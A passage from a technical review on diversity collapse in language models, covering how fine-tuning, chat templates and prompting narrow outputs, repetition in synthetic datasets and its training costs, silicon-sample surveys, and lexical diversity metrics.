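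Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their next experiment supports only a weaker claim. The model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies of it. Those copies were less than 1% of the examples, but they were the only examples about time, and the model was trained on the whole set about 14 times. SFT can evidently teach an unlikely image, but it needs more repetition. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a generous test, because models converge on many answers that never appear in their alignment data.

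The food metaphors also made the model's most common metaphors less frequent, which the conclusion leaves out. In a repeat that updated all the model's weights, photographs fell from 79% of the metaphors about nostalgia to 32%, and rivers fell from 57% of those about time to 39%, although no food appeared in any answer. Differences between training runs may account for part of this. A few odd examples may still make a model less predictable without teaching it to copy them, which is all a data-based remedy would need to do.

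### Base models prompted like assistants

The most direct evidence comes from base models with no fine-tuning at all. The plain prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which the model had to complete. The assistant-style prompt put "Sure! Happy to help." in front. Each model completed each prompt 100 times. With the assistant-style opening, these were the favourites:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
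|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The plain prompt gave more varied results, including time as a rubber band and as a worm. Some of that variety is spurious, because many completions did not follow the "[topic] is a [image]" pattern and the program that extracted the images misread them. But the greeting clearly had an effect, even though it contains no information about time or rivers.

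Time is an extreme case here, as it was for Schaeffer and colleagues. Across the other four topics, the favourite image accounts for 34% of answers on average, which is a strong preference, but about two thirds of the answers use other images.

Yang and colleagues proposed an earlier version of this idea in 2025. They suggested that alignment steers a model towards opening words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable continuations already present in the base model. They had the Llama 3 70B base model write answers, and let the much smaller Llama 3 8B assistant supply a word wherever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these interventions came early, and the base model's branching factor fell. However, predictions are also uncertain at points that determine what the text is about, so the assistant may have supplied content as well as style. The greeting in Fortier and colleagues'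 experiment is a cleaner test because it is the same for every topic.

A base model's output can also converge without an assistant's manner, and how much it converges depends on the prompt. When the prompt listed three well-known metaphors (a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm), 99% of the completions about time used a river or a thief. With three less familiar ones (a library, a garden and a kettle), only 29% did, and the rest were spread over 26 other images. Examples about nature led to more completions about mist, seeds and fog.

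### Latent preferences and latent narrowness

The claim that convergence is "latent" in a base model can mean two things. The first is that the base model already ranks the eventual favourite first. For example, a base model might write about sea voyages 40% of the time and its tuned version 90% of the time. Both have the same preference, but the tuned version has a much narrower distribution. If only the preference is latent, post-training is still responsible for most of the lost variety. The second possible meaning is that the base model already has the narrow distribution, and the right prompt can bring it out.

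For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. When told "Name a tree," for example, they answered "oak" 95% of the time. He then gave the same prompts to open models at each stage of training. In a typical category, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model's answers were about as varied as if it had chosen evenly among nine words. That number fell to 2.5 after SFT and to 2.1 after reinforcement learning. Part of the first drop occurs because base models often fail to answer the question.

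To avoid that problem, Parikh compared the probabilities that each model gave to the 105 models' top answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the favourite's share of the probability among these answers rose from 44% to 58%. In most categories, then, the preference existed before SFT, and SFT strengthened it.

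"Serendipity" is an exception. It was the most common reply to "Pick a word." across the 105 models, at 46%. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. The word occurs in only 395 of about 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of these, a simulated tool returns a random word, most often "serendipity". The link between the SFT data and the model's answer is only a correlation, and DPO and reinforcement learning later reduced the word's share to 2%. Still, it seems unlikely that SFT just uncovered a preference the base model already had.

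Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) come closer to showing latent narrowness in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*. They tested OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B at every training stage on 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a random integer, with 100 different openings to the answer for each task. The base models' choices depended heavily on the opening. For example, one opening made a model favour 7 and another made it favour 1. After SFT, the opening hardly mattered, and the choices under all 100 openings resembled those the base model had made under one particular opening. The later stages put still more probability on the same few numbers.

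The researchers picked the closest of 100 base distributions after seeing the SFT results, so some resemblance was to be expected. But a distribution chosen from one family's base model also predicted the other family's distribution after SFT. For two more open tasks, random colour names and one-word metaphors about time, none of their openings produced a matching distribution in the base model. Their results suggest that a base model holds many distributions and that SFT makes one of them the default, though why it is that one remains unexplained.

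### Changing favourites and assistant text in pretraining

If a base model holds many distributions, its most common answer under one prompt may not be its most common answer after fine-tuning. This was true of Llama 3.1 in three of Fortier and colleagues' five topics. Under the assistant-style prompt, the base model most often compared nostalgia to a time machine, language to a bridge and hope to a light. After they fine-tuned it, it most often compared them to a photograph, a map and a compass. OLMo 3 7B may have changed even more. Its base model called time a thief in 85% of completions, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues give for its SFT, DPO and final versions all call time a river. They give only one answer per stage, to a slightly different prompt.

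Word frequency alone does not seem to explain which answer models favour. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining data does not by itself predict what a model converges on. Parikh found that the models' favourite answer was also the one most common in general text in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only 4 of the 828 answers naming a vegetable were "potato". If models chose among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would make up 12% of answers on average, but it makes up 63%. The latent account could still be right, because a base model learns which words follow a given context as well as which words are common, but nobody can yet infer the preferences from the training data.

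Recent pretraining data can also include text written by AI assistants. A base model that becomes predictable after "Sure! Happy to help." may have learned this from transcripts of chatbots whose answers had already become less diverse. Fortier and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the other two models. The preference would then be latent in the base model but still result from alignment applied to other models.

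Older base models are less exposed to this problem. OpenAI's davinci, which predates ChatGPT, did not show text-davinci-002's strong preference for 97 as a random number. One prompt is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the preference was latent in davinci.

### The chat template as a trigger

According to *The Price of Format*, the chat template reduces diversity because a model that sees the same role markers throughout instruction tuning learns to associate them with a narrow kind of answer.

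Researchers gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with the full chat template and as bare text. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi-3.5 families. The nine tasks included answering everyday questions, finishing stories and recommending books. Bare text gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On ROCStory, a collection of short everyday stories, the average cosine distance between two answers across the five models was 0.25 with the template and 0.43 without it.

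The special tokens are not the only cause. Replacing them with meaningless strings increased variety only a little, and plain-text labels for the user and the assistant still left answers less varied than no labels at all. For stories, asking for creativity inside the template increased variety less than removing the template did. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the request raised the ROCStory score from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing the template raised it to 0.38.

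A model tuned with a template may give more varied answers without one simply because its answers are worse. In the most informative experiment, the researchers therefore also changed the training, fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same data with and without the template. In the table, diversity is the average distance between answers over six tasks, and accuracy is the share of school word problems solved.

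| Training format | Test format | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 39% |
| Template | Bare request | 0.52 | 24% |
| Bare request | Bare request | 0.51 | 44% |

Dropping the template only at test time increased diversity, but the model lost much of its accuracy, so some of the added variety was probably poor answers. The model trained and tested without a template was almost as varied and was more accurate than either alternative, which is good evidence that the template markers themselves do some harm. But the benefit was uneven. On two of the three story tasks, the model trained without a template scored only slightly higher than the one with it (0.40 against 0.36, and 0.39 against 0.38). The experiment also did not measure the base model's diversity, so it is unclear how much of the total loss the template accounts for.

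Both the template and "Sure! Happy to help." are cues that an assistant is about to speak. Output is less varied with such a cue than without it, whether the cue is removed from an aligned model's prompt or added to a base model's. But the base models had not had instruction tuning with a template, and three familiar metaphors narrowed their answers even without an assistant cue, so training on a template can't be the whole explanation. Such training may instead make one of the base model's many distributions the reliable response to a particular set of markers, which would fit what Samanta and colleagues saw at the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage.

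### Models that vary more than their target

If narrowness were built into language models, they should always be less varied than the people they imitate. But some of the models that Skobelev and colleagues tested were over-dispersed, with a collision ratio below 1. If C(p) = Σ pᵢ² is the collision probability, the chance that two answers drawn from a distribution p match, then the ratio for a model q and its target p is

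R = C(q) / C(p)

For long texts, where exact matches are rare, the average similarity of two answers takes the place of the chance of a match.

Fine-tuning on limited data can push R either way. Let b be the difference between the average distribution that repeated training runs produce and the target. Then the expected gap is

E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance between runs + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

The first two terms are never negative, so they push towards collapse. The last is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's common answers, and it can outweigh the others. Suppose the target is the storyteller, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a model always gives each of the four topics a 25% chance. The variance is zero, Σ bᵢ² is 0.05 and the last term is −0.10. The gap is therefore −0.05, and R is 0.25/0.30 ≈ 0.83.

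Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A model that has learned its target almost perfectly must therefore be about as varied as the target. In practice, their four small models came within 10% of the right ratio, which is 1, on three opinion surveys after roughly 3,000 examples of human answers. Training on too little data could move the ratio away from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1 and rose to 2.22 before recovering. On programming problems, the two Qwen models were too varied at first and the two Gemma models were not varied enough, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards 1.

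In Parikh's comparison with people, the models were more concentrated than American students in 18 of 20 categories. But when asked to name a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' most common answer made up only 31% of their responses. The students' collision probability is therefore at least 0.66² ≈ 0.44 and the models' is at most 0.31, so R is no higher than about 0.7. The models have no home country to name, so few would take their more varied answers as a sign of greater imagination.

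The collision ratio measures how narrow a model's answers are, regardless of which answers are common. A model that reversed the storyteller's shares and wrote about talking foxes 40% of the time would have a ratio of exactly 1. Because Skobelev and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, their results do not show where the initial narrowness came from. They do show that fine-tuning can remove it, at least when the model chooses among listed survey answers. This counts against the view that SFT data can only amplify what was already present after pretraining.

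### Predictions that would separate the accounts

The latent-preference and training-data accounts both predict that SFT makes answers more uniform, but they differ on what determines which answer becomes most common. If preferences come from pretraining, two base models that favour different answers should still do so after fine-tuning on the same data. If preferences come from the fine-tuning data, both models should end up favouring the same answer, and changing the teacher that wrote the examples should change that answer. Nobody has yet run this crossed experiment on metaphors. The apparent switch from thief to river in OLMo 3 supports the training-data account, while the stable ranking in most of Parikh's categories supports the latent-preference account.

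Researchers could test whether the preferences depend on assistant transcripts by using a base model trained only on text from before late 2022. If the greeting made this model converge on the same images, imitation of chatbots could not be the reason. If the greeting had no effect, much of the evidence from Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 would no longer be convincing.

Narrowness needs a separate test, because a model can keep its favourite metaphor and still become more varied. One could fine-tune a base model on many different good metaphors for each topic, all used equally often. If the narrowness is latent in the base model, the fine-tuned model should still settle on rivers and shadows. If it comes from the fine-tuning data, the answers should spread out, as the survey answers did. Fortier and colleagues added only one metaphor per topic at a time, or copies of the same one, and they acknowledge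 that broader changes to the training data might produce different patterns.

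## Repetition in synthetic datasets and its cost

Someone who needs ten thousand training texts often sends a model the same prompt repeatedly. Each request starts with an empty context, so the model has no record of what it has already written. The texts are therefore independent samples from the model's output distribution, and any skew in that distribution carries over to the dataset.

Suppose the storyteller writes 100 stories, each with the original 10% chance of featuring a talking fox. We expect 10 fox stories, and the chance of getting none is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Sharpening with an exponent of 3, as in the typicality example, cuts that 10% chance to 1%. We then expect one fox story, and the chance of getting none rises to 0.99^100, or about 37%.

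A larger dataset would include stories about foxes again, but the proportions would still be skewed. Among 10,000 stories from the sharpened storyteller, about 100 would feature foxes and 6,400 would feature sea voyages. Two stories picked at random would share a topic 49% of the time, compared with 30% before sharpening.

Repetition also grows with the length of a run, even if the model's output distribution never changes, because each new output has more earlier ones it could repeat. If a model is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 exam questions each time, its 11th question has a 1% chance of repeating an earlier one, and its 1,001st has a 63% chance.

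### The same request two hundred times

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured repetition across batches of generated ideas, which they call cross-batch mode collapse. They asked GPT-5 mini for five ideas at a time, 200 times in each of three domains, producing 1,000 ideas per domain. They counted two ideas as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeded 0.85. The share of ideas in the last 50 batches that nearly duplicated one from the first 50 was 4% for sustainable packaging, 8.4% for creative writing prompts, and 34% for exam questions in introductory biology and computer science.

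The requests were independent, so the model drew from the same distribution in batch 200 as in batch 1, although Lingo and Chhajer describe this as a progressive loss of diversity. The rates are better understood as the overlap between two samples of 250 ideas. A model that chose evenly among about 600 exam questions would produce an overlap of 34%, and one that chose evenly among about 6,000 packaging ideas would produce 4%. Introductory biology has a fairly standard syllabus, so teachers who wrote 1,000 questions independently might also repeat one another, but the study has no human comparison.

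The rates also depend on how one measures similarity. When the researchers used a second embedding model on the same packaging ideas and kept the threshold at 0.85, the rate fell from 4% to 0.8%. Each domain's figure comes from a single run. Three runs on packaging averaged 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the difference between packaging and writing prompts may be noise, but the rate for exam questions is far from both.

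### A memory, a filter and a changing prompt

Lingo and Chhajer's remedy has three parts:

- **An obviousness filter.** The model estimates how likely another model would be to produce each idea, and the program discards ideas that score 0.10 or more. This adapts the method of *Verbalized Sampling*.
- **A memory.** The program stores the embedding of every accepted idea and rejects any new idea whose similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.85.
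- **A changing prompt.** Each request lists the ten latest ideas, five from overcrowded areas, and the number of ideas in each category. It also includes one of four instructions in rotation: fill the emptiest categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from another industry, or obey an extreme constraint such as working without electricity.

The researchers tested the parts on packaging, both separately and together. The table shows, for one run of each method, the near-duplicate rate and the number of clusters of similar ideas an algorithm found.

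| Method | Near-duplicates | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5.6% | 2 |
| Filter only | 3.2% | 14 |
| Memory only | 0% | 9 |
| Changing prompt only | 2.8% | 17 |
| Filter and memory | 0% | 2 |
| Changing prompt and memory | 0% | 19 |
| All three | 0% | 18 |

Every method with a memory scores 0%, partly because the memory rejects ideas using the same embedding and threshold as the measure. The cluster counts are a more independent test, but they are unstable. Over three runs, the plain prompt produced 2, 14 and 17 clusters of at least five ideas, while the full method produced 18, 18 and 17. But with a minimum of three ideas per cluster, the plain prompt averaged 32.7 clusters and the full method 19.7.

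The obviousness filter seems to contribute little. Of the 1,000 packaging ideas that the full method generated, the program accepted 950 and rejected the other 50 as duplicates, so the filter removed none. The prompt sets a target probability below 0.10, and the model apparently gave every idea a score in that range. With the plain prompt, 852 of the 1,000 ideas scored 0.10 or more. The scores were also almost uncorrelated with an idea's distance from the average idea (r = −0.065).

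The evidence for the changing prompt is stronger, because with it the model produced fewer duplicates for the memory to reject. Rejections fell from 15.5% to 8.1% for exam questions, and from 30.1% to 11% for packaging ideas written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The instruction to fill empty categories was the least effective. The model had invented 707 category names for 950 ideas, so nearly every category looked empty. The whole procedure cost about $0.50 per 1,000 ideas.

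A simpler way to give a model some memory of what it has written is to request more items at once. In *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025) had GPT-4.1 nano write either one or 20 software requirements per request. With 20, the items repeated three-word sequences about a quarter less often, and the average similarity of their embeddings fell by 22% to 28%. The model can still repeat itself across requests, but producing the same number of items takes only a twentieth as many requests.

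### Seeding with words, topics and personas

Dataset makers knew about the problem early and usually dealt with it by varying the prompt. Self-Instruct (2022), a method for having a model write its own training tasks, began with 175 tasks written by people. It included a few tasks in each request as examples and discarded new instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones. Alpaca (2023), a set of 52,000 examples from Stanford University, used much the same method with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Magpie (2024) gave an assistant only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no seed tasks, and the model continued with a request of the kind a user might make.

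Most later comparisons with these datasets come from papers that introduce a competing dataset. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) plots its instructions and Alpaca's on a two-dimensional map of embeddings, and its instructions cover more area. This is weak evidence, because such maps preserve which texts are neighbours but distort the distances between them. *PIKA* (2025) describes its dataset as more diverse than Magpie-Pro, one of the Magpie collections, but Magpie-Pro scores higher on the paper's own measure of diversity, the average distance from an instruction to its nearest neighbour (0.598 against 0.497). This measure also falls as a dataset grows, because the instructions are packed more closely together.

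TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories that researchers use to train very small models. According to *TinyStories* (2023), plain requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced very repetitive stories even at a high temperature. The dataset's creators therefore picked a random verb, noun and adjective for each story and told the model to use all three. They also asked for features such as a dialogue or a bad ending.

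Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found that 59% of the stories still contain "once upon a time", 28% contain "there was a little" and 17% contain "a little girl named". The random words changed what the stories mentioned but not how they began. Human fairy tales also begin with set phrases, but the audit included no human-written stories for comparison.

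Finke and colleagues then built a replacement, SimpleStories, using GPT-4o mini to write about 2 million stories in English and about 2 million in Japanese. Each prompt specifies a topic, a theme, a style and a narrative feature. It also specifies the part of speech and initial letter of the story's first word, so that stories diverge from the start. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", occurs in only 7.5% of the English stories, even though they are longer than those in TinyStories and so more likely to contain any given phrase.

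Some familiar phrases still recur. "The sun began to" occurs in 5% of stories, "a boy named Leo" in 2.7%, and "was not just a" in 2.4%. Leo is also one of the names that Mozo Quesada and colleagues found in all four languages they studied, although here it may come from a list of names in the prompt. Grammar varies less than wording. At least one of the dataset's 100 most common grammatical patterns appears in 89% of its stories, compared with 100% for TinyStories.

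Some of the seeds may hardly affect the stories. When GPT-4o mini tried to identify a story's seeds from its text, it chose the right topic 49% of the time, but the right theme only 22.5%, the right narrative feature 15.5% and the right style 14.5%. All four rates beat chance, and a better judge might score higher. But if the style seed often has no noticeable effect on the text, a dataset with dozens of style labels may contain far fewer distinct styles.

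Persona Hub extends seeding to a billion short descriptions of people. A developer can ask a model for a question that each person might ask. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared instructions from Persona Hub, and others that the developers of Tülu 3 generated from its personas, with two human-written sets. Both synthetic sets were less diverse on all five measures. For example, a compression program, which saves space by exploiting repetition, shrank them 2.84-fold and 3.20-fold, but the human sets only 2.58-fold and 2.47-fold. Language models also wrote the personas, so the seeds themselves may be skewed.

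The same study tested whether detail in a persona helps. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 answered 100 creative writing requests as each of 100 personas, described either in full or by an opening phrase such as "a PR manager". Full descriptions gave no meaningful gain over short ones. Either kind of persona helped a little, lowering Llama's compression ratio from 2.77 without a persona to 2.71. Telling Llama to keep its answers about as short as the human ones, without a persona, lowered the ratio more, to 2.57. Personas did not improve either model's results on a measure meant to capture similarity of meaning.

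However, Kambhatla and colleagues calculated each score over answers to 100 different requests, which already supply most of the variety. Personas might help more when a developer repeats a single request, though the study suggests they won't if that request is long. The longer the request, the more alike the answers were under the full and short persona descriptions, apparently because detailed instructions outweigh the persona.

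### Starting from real text

A real document already contains more detail than a topic or a persona, so nobody has to invent it. For Cosmopedia (2024), a large collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories, the company Hugging Face seeded most prompts with extracts from web pages. A model can also rewrite a real text instead of writing a new one around it.

*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) compared rewrites of real messages with conversations generated from scratch. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro remove the offensive content from 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board while keeping the rest, and generate another 100,000 short conversations from a prompt. In samples of 10,000 texts from each set, the average overlap in two-word sequences between texts was 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewrites and 0.012 for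 the generated conversations, about three times as high. The generated conversations were also closer together on average in embedding space, at a distance of 0.99 compared with 1.1 for the rewrites, and formed several dense clusters on a map of the embeddings.

The gap may reflect genre as well as method. People on an anonymous forum write in fragments, slang and insults, and a model asked for conversations hasn't been told to write that way. A fairer test would have had the model invent forum posts. Rewriting also preserves any skew in the source, so a dataset made from a politics board will be mostly about politics.

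The rewrites kept enough of the human style to affect a model trained on them. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemini model on the rewrites and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to spot which replies came from a language model. It missed 31% of the tuned model's replies, compared with 4% before tuning. The main drawback is that rewriting a dataset can take up to about a third of the computation needed to train a model on it.

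### What repetition costs in training

Most directly, repetition forces researchers to discard text they have generated. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a benchmark paper for Russian-language models, cut 78,000 synthetic instructions to 26,000 by removing those with similar meanings. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026), Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed, using open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Their filter set a strict limit on word overlap and also removed texts too close to the human data, so a looser one would have discarded less.

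A model trained on repetitive data can learn the repetition. Finke and colleagues examined the weights of a one-layer model trained on TinyStories and found that the strongest link between two tokens was from the start of a text to "once". The link from "once" to "upon" ranked 70th among about 10 million possible pairs. In the model trained on SimpleStories, links between whole words were spread more evenly.

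It is harder to establish whether repetition makes a trained model worse at its task, because methods that add variety usually change other things too. El-Hajjami and Salinesi trained classifiers on 500 synthetic requirements per label and tested them on real ones. They also had a program rewrite the 20-item prompt to maximize the distance between the items' embeddings. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores in percent. F1 combines how many of the relevant cases a classifier finds with how often the cases it flags are correct.

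| Task | 1 item per request | 20 items | 20 items, optimized prompt | Human-written data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 32.5 | 76.3 | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| Quality | 43.0 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Functional | 36.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Defects | 41.4 | 52.6 | 44.8 | 37.2 |

Requesting 20 items at once, rather than one at a time, improved classifier scores on every task by 6 to 44 points. A classifier that always gave the more common answer would score about 49% on security and 47% on functional requirements. The classifiers trained on one-at-a-time data scored lower than that on both tasks, so they must have learned something misleading from the data rather than just too little. The two conditions also used different prompt templates, so variety may explain only part of the improvement.

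Optimizing the prompt for diversity gave mixed results. It reduced repeated phrases by 10% to 19% on all four tasks but hardly changed embedding similarity, the measure it targeted. The classifier gained 32.5 points on functional requirements but lost 7.8 on defects. Synthetic data beat human data by the most on defects, where there were only 131 real examples for six kinds of defect.

Lingo and Chhajer also trained classifiers, but tested them on a held-out part of the same synthetic data. For exam questions, the classifier scored 83.8% when trained on the plain prompt's data and 12.7% when trained on data from their full method. The full method left only 54 training examples after they dropped small categories. When they relaxed the memory's threshold to 0.90, 164 examples remained and the score rose to 44.9%. The plain prompt's score is probably inflated, because near-duplicates of the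 training questions could end up in the test portion. Any synthetic test set split from a repetitive dataset carries this risk.

### When more variety does not help

In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) varied the diversity of synthetic data in steps, building seven datasets of about 30,000 examples for each of two tasks, answering questions about long documents and completing five-sentence stories. For the questions, they lowered diversity by replacing new questions with paraphrases of others. For the stories, they changed the number of topics each prompt drew from. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and two Llama models (1 and 8 billion) on each dataset and measured how well the models predicted human-written examples.

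In the main experiment, prediction improved as diversity rose. Yet every synthetic dataset did worse than human data of the same kind, even the story datasets whose wording scored as more varied than that of the human stories. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the synthetic and human stories. On their measure, where 0 means identical distributions, the synthetic questions were within 0.012 of the human ones, but the distance was 2.45 for the stories with the fewest topics and 3.02 for those with the most. This mismatch could explain why human data did better, but not why the synthetic stories with the most topics did better than the other synthetic stories despite being the farthest from the human ones.

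The benefit of diversity was also less consistent in smaller or mixed datasets. On questions, the 1-billion-parameter model improved and then declined as diversity increased, while GPT-2 got worse, perhaps because it was too small to learn from such varied examples. Replacing even 10% of a human dataset with the most diverse synthetic text made predictions worse. Adding synthetic questions to a small set of 2,204 human ones improved performance at first, and the less diverse questions helped more. Adding synthetic stories to 2,000 human ones gradually made performance worse, although it increased the variety of the data.

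These results measure how well a model predicts human text, not how useful the model is. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) found that more diverse synthetic data improved the scores of models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary performance benchmarks. But removing duplicates doesn't close the gap with human data. After their strict filtering, Lago and colleagues trained a classifier to sort film-review sentences into five degrees of sentiment. It was right 38% to 43% of the time when trained on synthetic data from four models, and 58% when trained on the same amount of human data. Wrong labels and unrealistic examples could both explain this difference, and counting duplicates would not detect either.

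### One source or several

Developers can also use more than one model to write the data. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that using too few teacher models had made the output of Olmo 3's Think version less diverse. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested the effect of using several models more directly. They took about 15,000 questions with human answers and replaced the answers with either those of one Llama 3.1 model or a mixture from four models by different developers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 assistants on each version and on the human answers.

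The synthetic answers were about three times as long as the human ones and shared more wording. To see whether this narrowed the tuned models' output, the researchers measured the perplexity of each model's answers under the original Llama model, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, perplexity was 1.30 before tuning, 1.26 after tuning on one synthetic source, 1.38 after tuning on four, and 2.68 after tuning on human answers. Using four sources thus prevented the decline, but raised perplexity by only about 6% as much as human answers did. The models tuned on four sources also predicted human text better than those tuned on one.

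Since the single source was always a Llama model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was training on its own answers in that condition and would naturally stay predictable to itself. The 70-billion-parameter Llama provides a partial check, as its perplexity was 1.15 after training on its own answers, 1.27 after training on those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 1.26 after training on those of four sources of about its own size. One unfamiliar source had as much effect as four, which suggests that novelty to the trained model matters at least as much as the number of sources. Perplexity is an indirect measure of diversity, because a model that repeated one unusual answer every time could still score high. Schaffelder and Gatt found less effect on a direct measure of variety in meaning.

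Mixing sources of training answers had an uneven effect on how the models judged summaries. Before tuning, the smaller Llama favoured its own news summaries over others' by 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no preference. This fell to 0.19 after training on answers from one source, 0.16 with four sources, and about zero with human answers. The larger Llama also strongly preferred model-written summaries to human ones, by 0.62. Training on answers from the largest models lowered this only to 0.61, whether the answers came from one model or four.

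### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use synthetic answers as data about people. They describe a person to a model, for example by age, sex and political party, and have it answer a survey in that role. The results, often called silicon samples, are useful only if they reproduce both the average opinion and the disagreement among people.

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama with respondents to the American National Election Studies. On abortion, more than 95% of respondents gave the same answer in 40% of real demographic subgroups and 80% of simulated ones. A subgroup with only a few real respondents can be unanimous by chance, so the 40% figure may overstate how much people agree.

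The narrowing is even greater in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which uses the World Values Survey. Simulated answers varied less than real ones on every question, and their standard deviation averaged only 23% or 24% of the real figure, depending on the sampling method. The models came closest on attitudes to homosexuality in Singapore, at 70% or 66% of the real standard deviation. They did worst on serious moral wrongs, which nearly every simulated person condemned in the same terms.

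Simulated answers that vary too little could badly mislead someone planning a real survey. The number of respondents needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If the simulated answers to a question had 24% of the true standard deviation, their variance would be about 6% of the true value, and the planner would recruit one person for every 17 needed.

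Simulated respondents can match the spread of answers to each question and still fail to represent many real people. Suppose half of a population supports a tax, half supports a dam, and all four combinations of views are equally common. A model that produced only people who support both and people who support neither, in equal numbers, would match both percentages, but half the population would have no counterpart. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far each real respondent was from the nearest simulated one across a whole survey. On two American surveys, all six models left some real respondents without a close simulated match. In the main tests, the models did worse than a program that picked each answer independently according to the real percentages.

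Diversity collapse may explain why simulated respondents vary less than real people, but the studies compare aligned models with people, not with their base models. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) calls low output diversity a plausible mechanism for the reduced variance in its simulated respondents, but notes that this does not establish alignment as the cause. The prompt may also contribute. Two real people of the same age, sex and party differ in many ways that the description leaves out, and a model that gives the most likely answer for that description will give the same answer for both.

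## Automatic measures of diversity and why they disagree

Most of the findings so far rest on scores that a program computes from a set of texts. These scores are sensitive to choices unrelated to the texts. For example, changing the embedding model alone cut Lingo and Chhajer's near-duplicate rate for packaging ideas to a fifth. Two scores can also move in opposite directions on the same texts, usually because they measure different properties.

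### Counting words and phrases

The simplest measures count repeated wording. Distinct-n takes every sequence of n tokens in a set of texts and divides the number of different sequences, N, by the total number, C:

distinct-n = N / C

The score is 1 if no sequence occurs twice. It falls as texts get longer, because each extra word adds to C but adds to N only if it is new. Psycholinguists noticed this decades ago when they measured children's speech in the same way. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for it by dividing N by the number of different tokens expected if a program drew C tokens at random, all equally likely, from a vocabulary of V. The result is called expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD:

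EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

A random sample of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 contains about 99.5 distinct tokens, and a sample of 10,000 contains about 6,321. Distinct-1 therefore falls from 0.995 to 0.63 even though the source is the same, while EAD stays at 1.

The correction can reverse a ranking. When Liu and colleagues compared ten ways of training dialogue models, the FL method scored higher than UL on distinct-1 (2.38 against 2.35), but UL, whose replies were slightly longer, scored higher on EAD (5.23 against 5.09). The correction is only approximate, because it assumes that all words are equally likely, which is not true of real language. It kept scores stable across lengths for film subtitles and Reddit posts, but on Twitter data EAD still fell as texts got longer.

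Self-BLEU measures overlap between texts. BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the collection as the references and averages over all K texts:

self-BLEU = (1/K) Σ BLEU(text i, all the other texts)

A high self-BLEU score means little diversity. *Texygen* (2018), a benchmarking platform that introduced the measure, shows that the ranking of two models can change with the length of the word sequences compared. LeakGAN, an early text generator, scored as more repetitive than TextGAN with sequences of up to two words (0.966 against 0.942), less repetitive with up to three (0.913 against 0.931), and more repetitive again with up to four. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of texts, which makes self-BLEU impractical for large collections, according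 to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021).

None of these measures can recognize a paraphrase, so one plot told in four different wordings would score as diverse on all of them.

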